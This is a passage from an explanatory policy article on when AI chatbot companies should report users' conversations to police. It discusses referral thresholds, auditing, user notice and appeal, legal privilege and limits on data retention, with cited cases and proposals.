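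Published thresholds would tell users which facts could lead a company to report them. Cheon and colleagues would normally require an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person, place or group before a company reports a user. They would allow an exception when a chat shows concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a reviewer has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. Publishing the rule could help attackers avoid detection, so they would keep the detection software secret. An attacker who knows the rule can still avoid mentioning a weapon, so secrecy only partly solves the problem.

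Companies might lose less trust than they fear by clearly telling users that conversations may be reported, if those users respond as pupils did in the 1997 experiment on doctors' promises of confidentiality with exceptions.

The New York and California laws put crisis support before police in cases of self-harm. Cheon and colleagues also recommend keeping these cases away from the police, partly because suicide isn't a crime in most countries. There is little evidence that this approach works. In the survey of people who had turned to AI in a crisis, none reported contacting a helpline afterwards. Someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance, and in the United States an emergency call may also bring police.

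**Independent oversight** could show whether companies report too many people or too few. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, proposes that companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may be linked to crime (The Star, 2026, *When chatbots are used to plan violence*). Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, so a similar system for chatbots could send officials far more private chats. An auditor could instead check a random sample of referrals and closed cases on the company's premises. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, did something similar with Gaggle's alerts.

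**Notice and appeal** would let a user correct a mistake after the danger has passed. This looks feasible because five of the six companies already say they notify users about government requests for their data, and Google and Meta describe sending delayed notices after emergencies. None of the companies promises to notify users about its own referrals. An appeal could correct the company's records and help an auditor count errors.

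Cheon and colleagues also want to require a judge's approval before a referred chat can be used to punish someone for writing it. American law already restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients in a similar way. Their proposal could matter to the Florida woman who told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Police arrested her for making written threats, but some threat laws assume that another person received the threat or could see it. The proposal would still let prosecutors use such a chat as evidence of a different crime.

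Legal privilege would stop courts from forcing companies to disclose some conversations, much as it protects what patients tell psychotherapists. Sam Altman has suggested this for personal conversations with AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replies that even a therapist's privilege may not apply when someone is about to be harmed (UW Tech Policy Lab, 2026, *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*). Privilege wouldn't by itself stop a company from scanning chats. It would mainly help people whose confessions involve no danger, such as a woman whose husband's lawyer wants her chats for a divorce case.

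**Limits on storage and disclosure** would leave less for hackers, lawyers and police to obtain. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies send only relevant excerpts and that police go to court for the rest. But these limits can also hide context that would clear a user. If the company had deleted the man's conversation about his thriller after a week, the reviewer would have seen only the threat. In the Brazilian case, the farmer's lawyer objects that investigators received his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A company that sends excerpts would therefore need to include anything that might support an innocent explanation.
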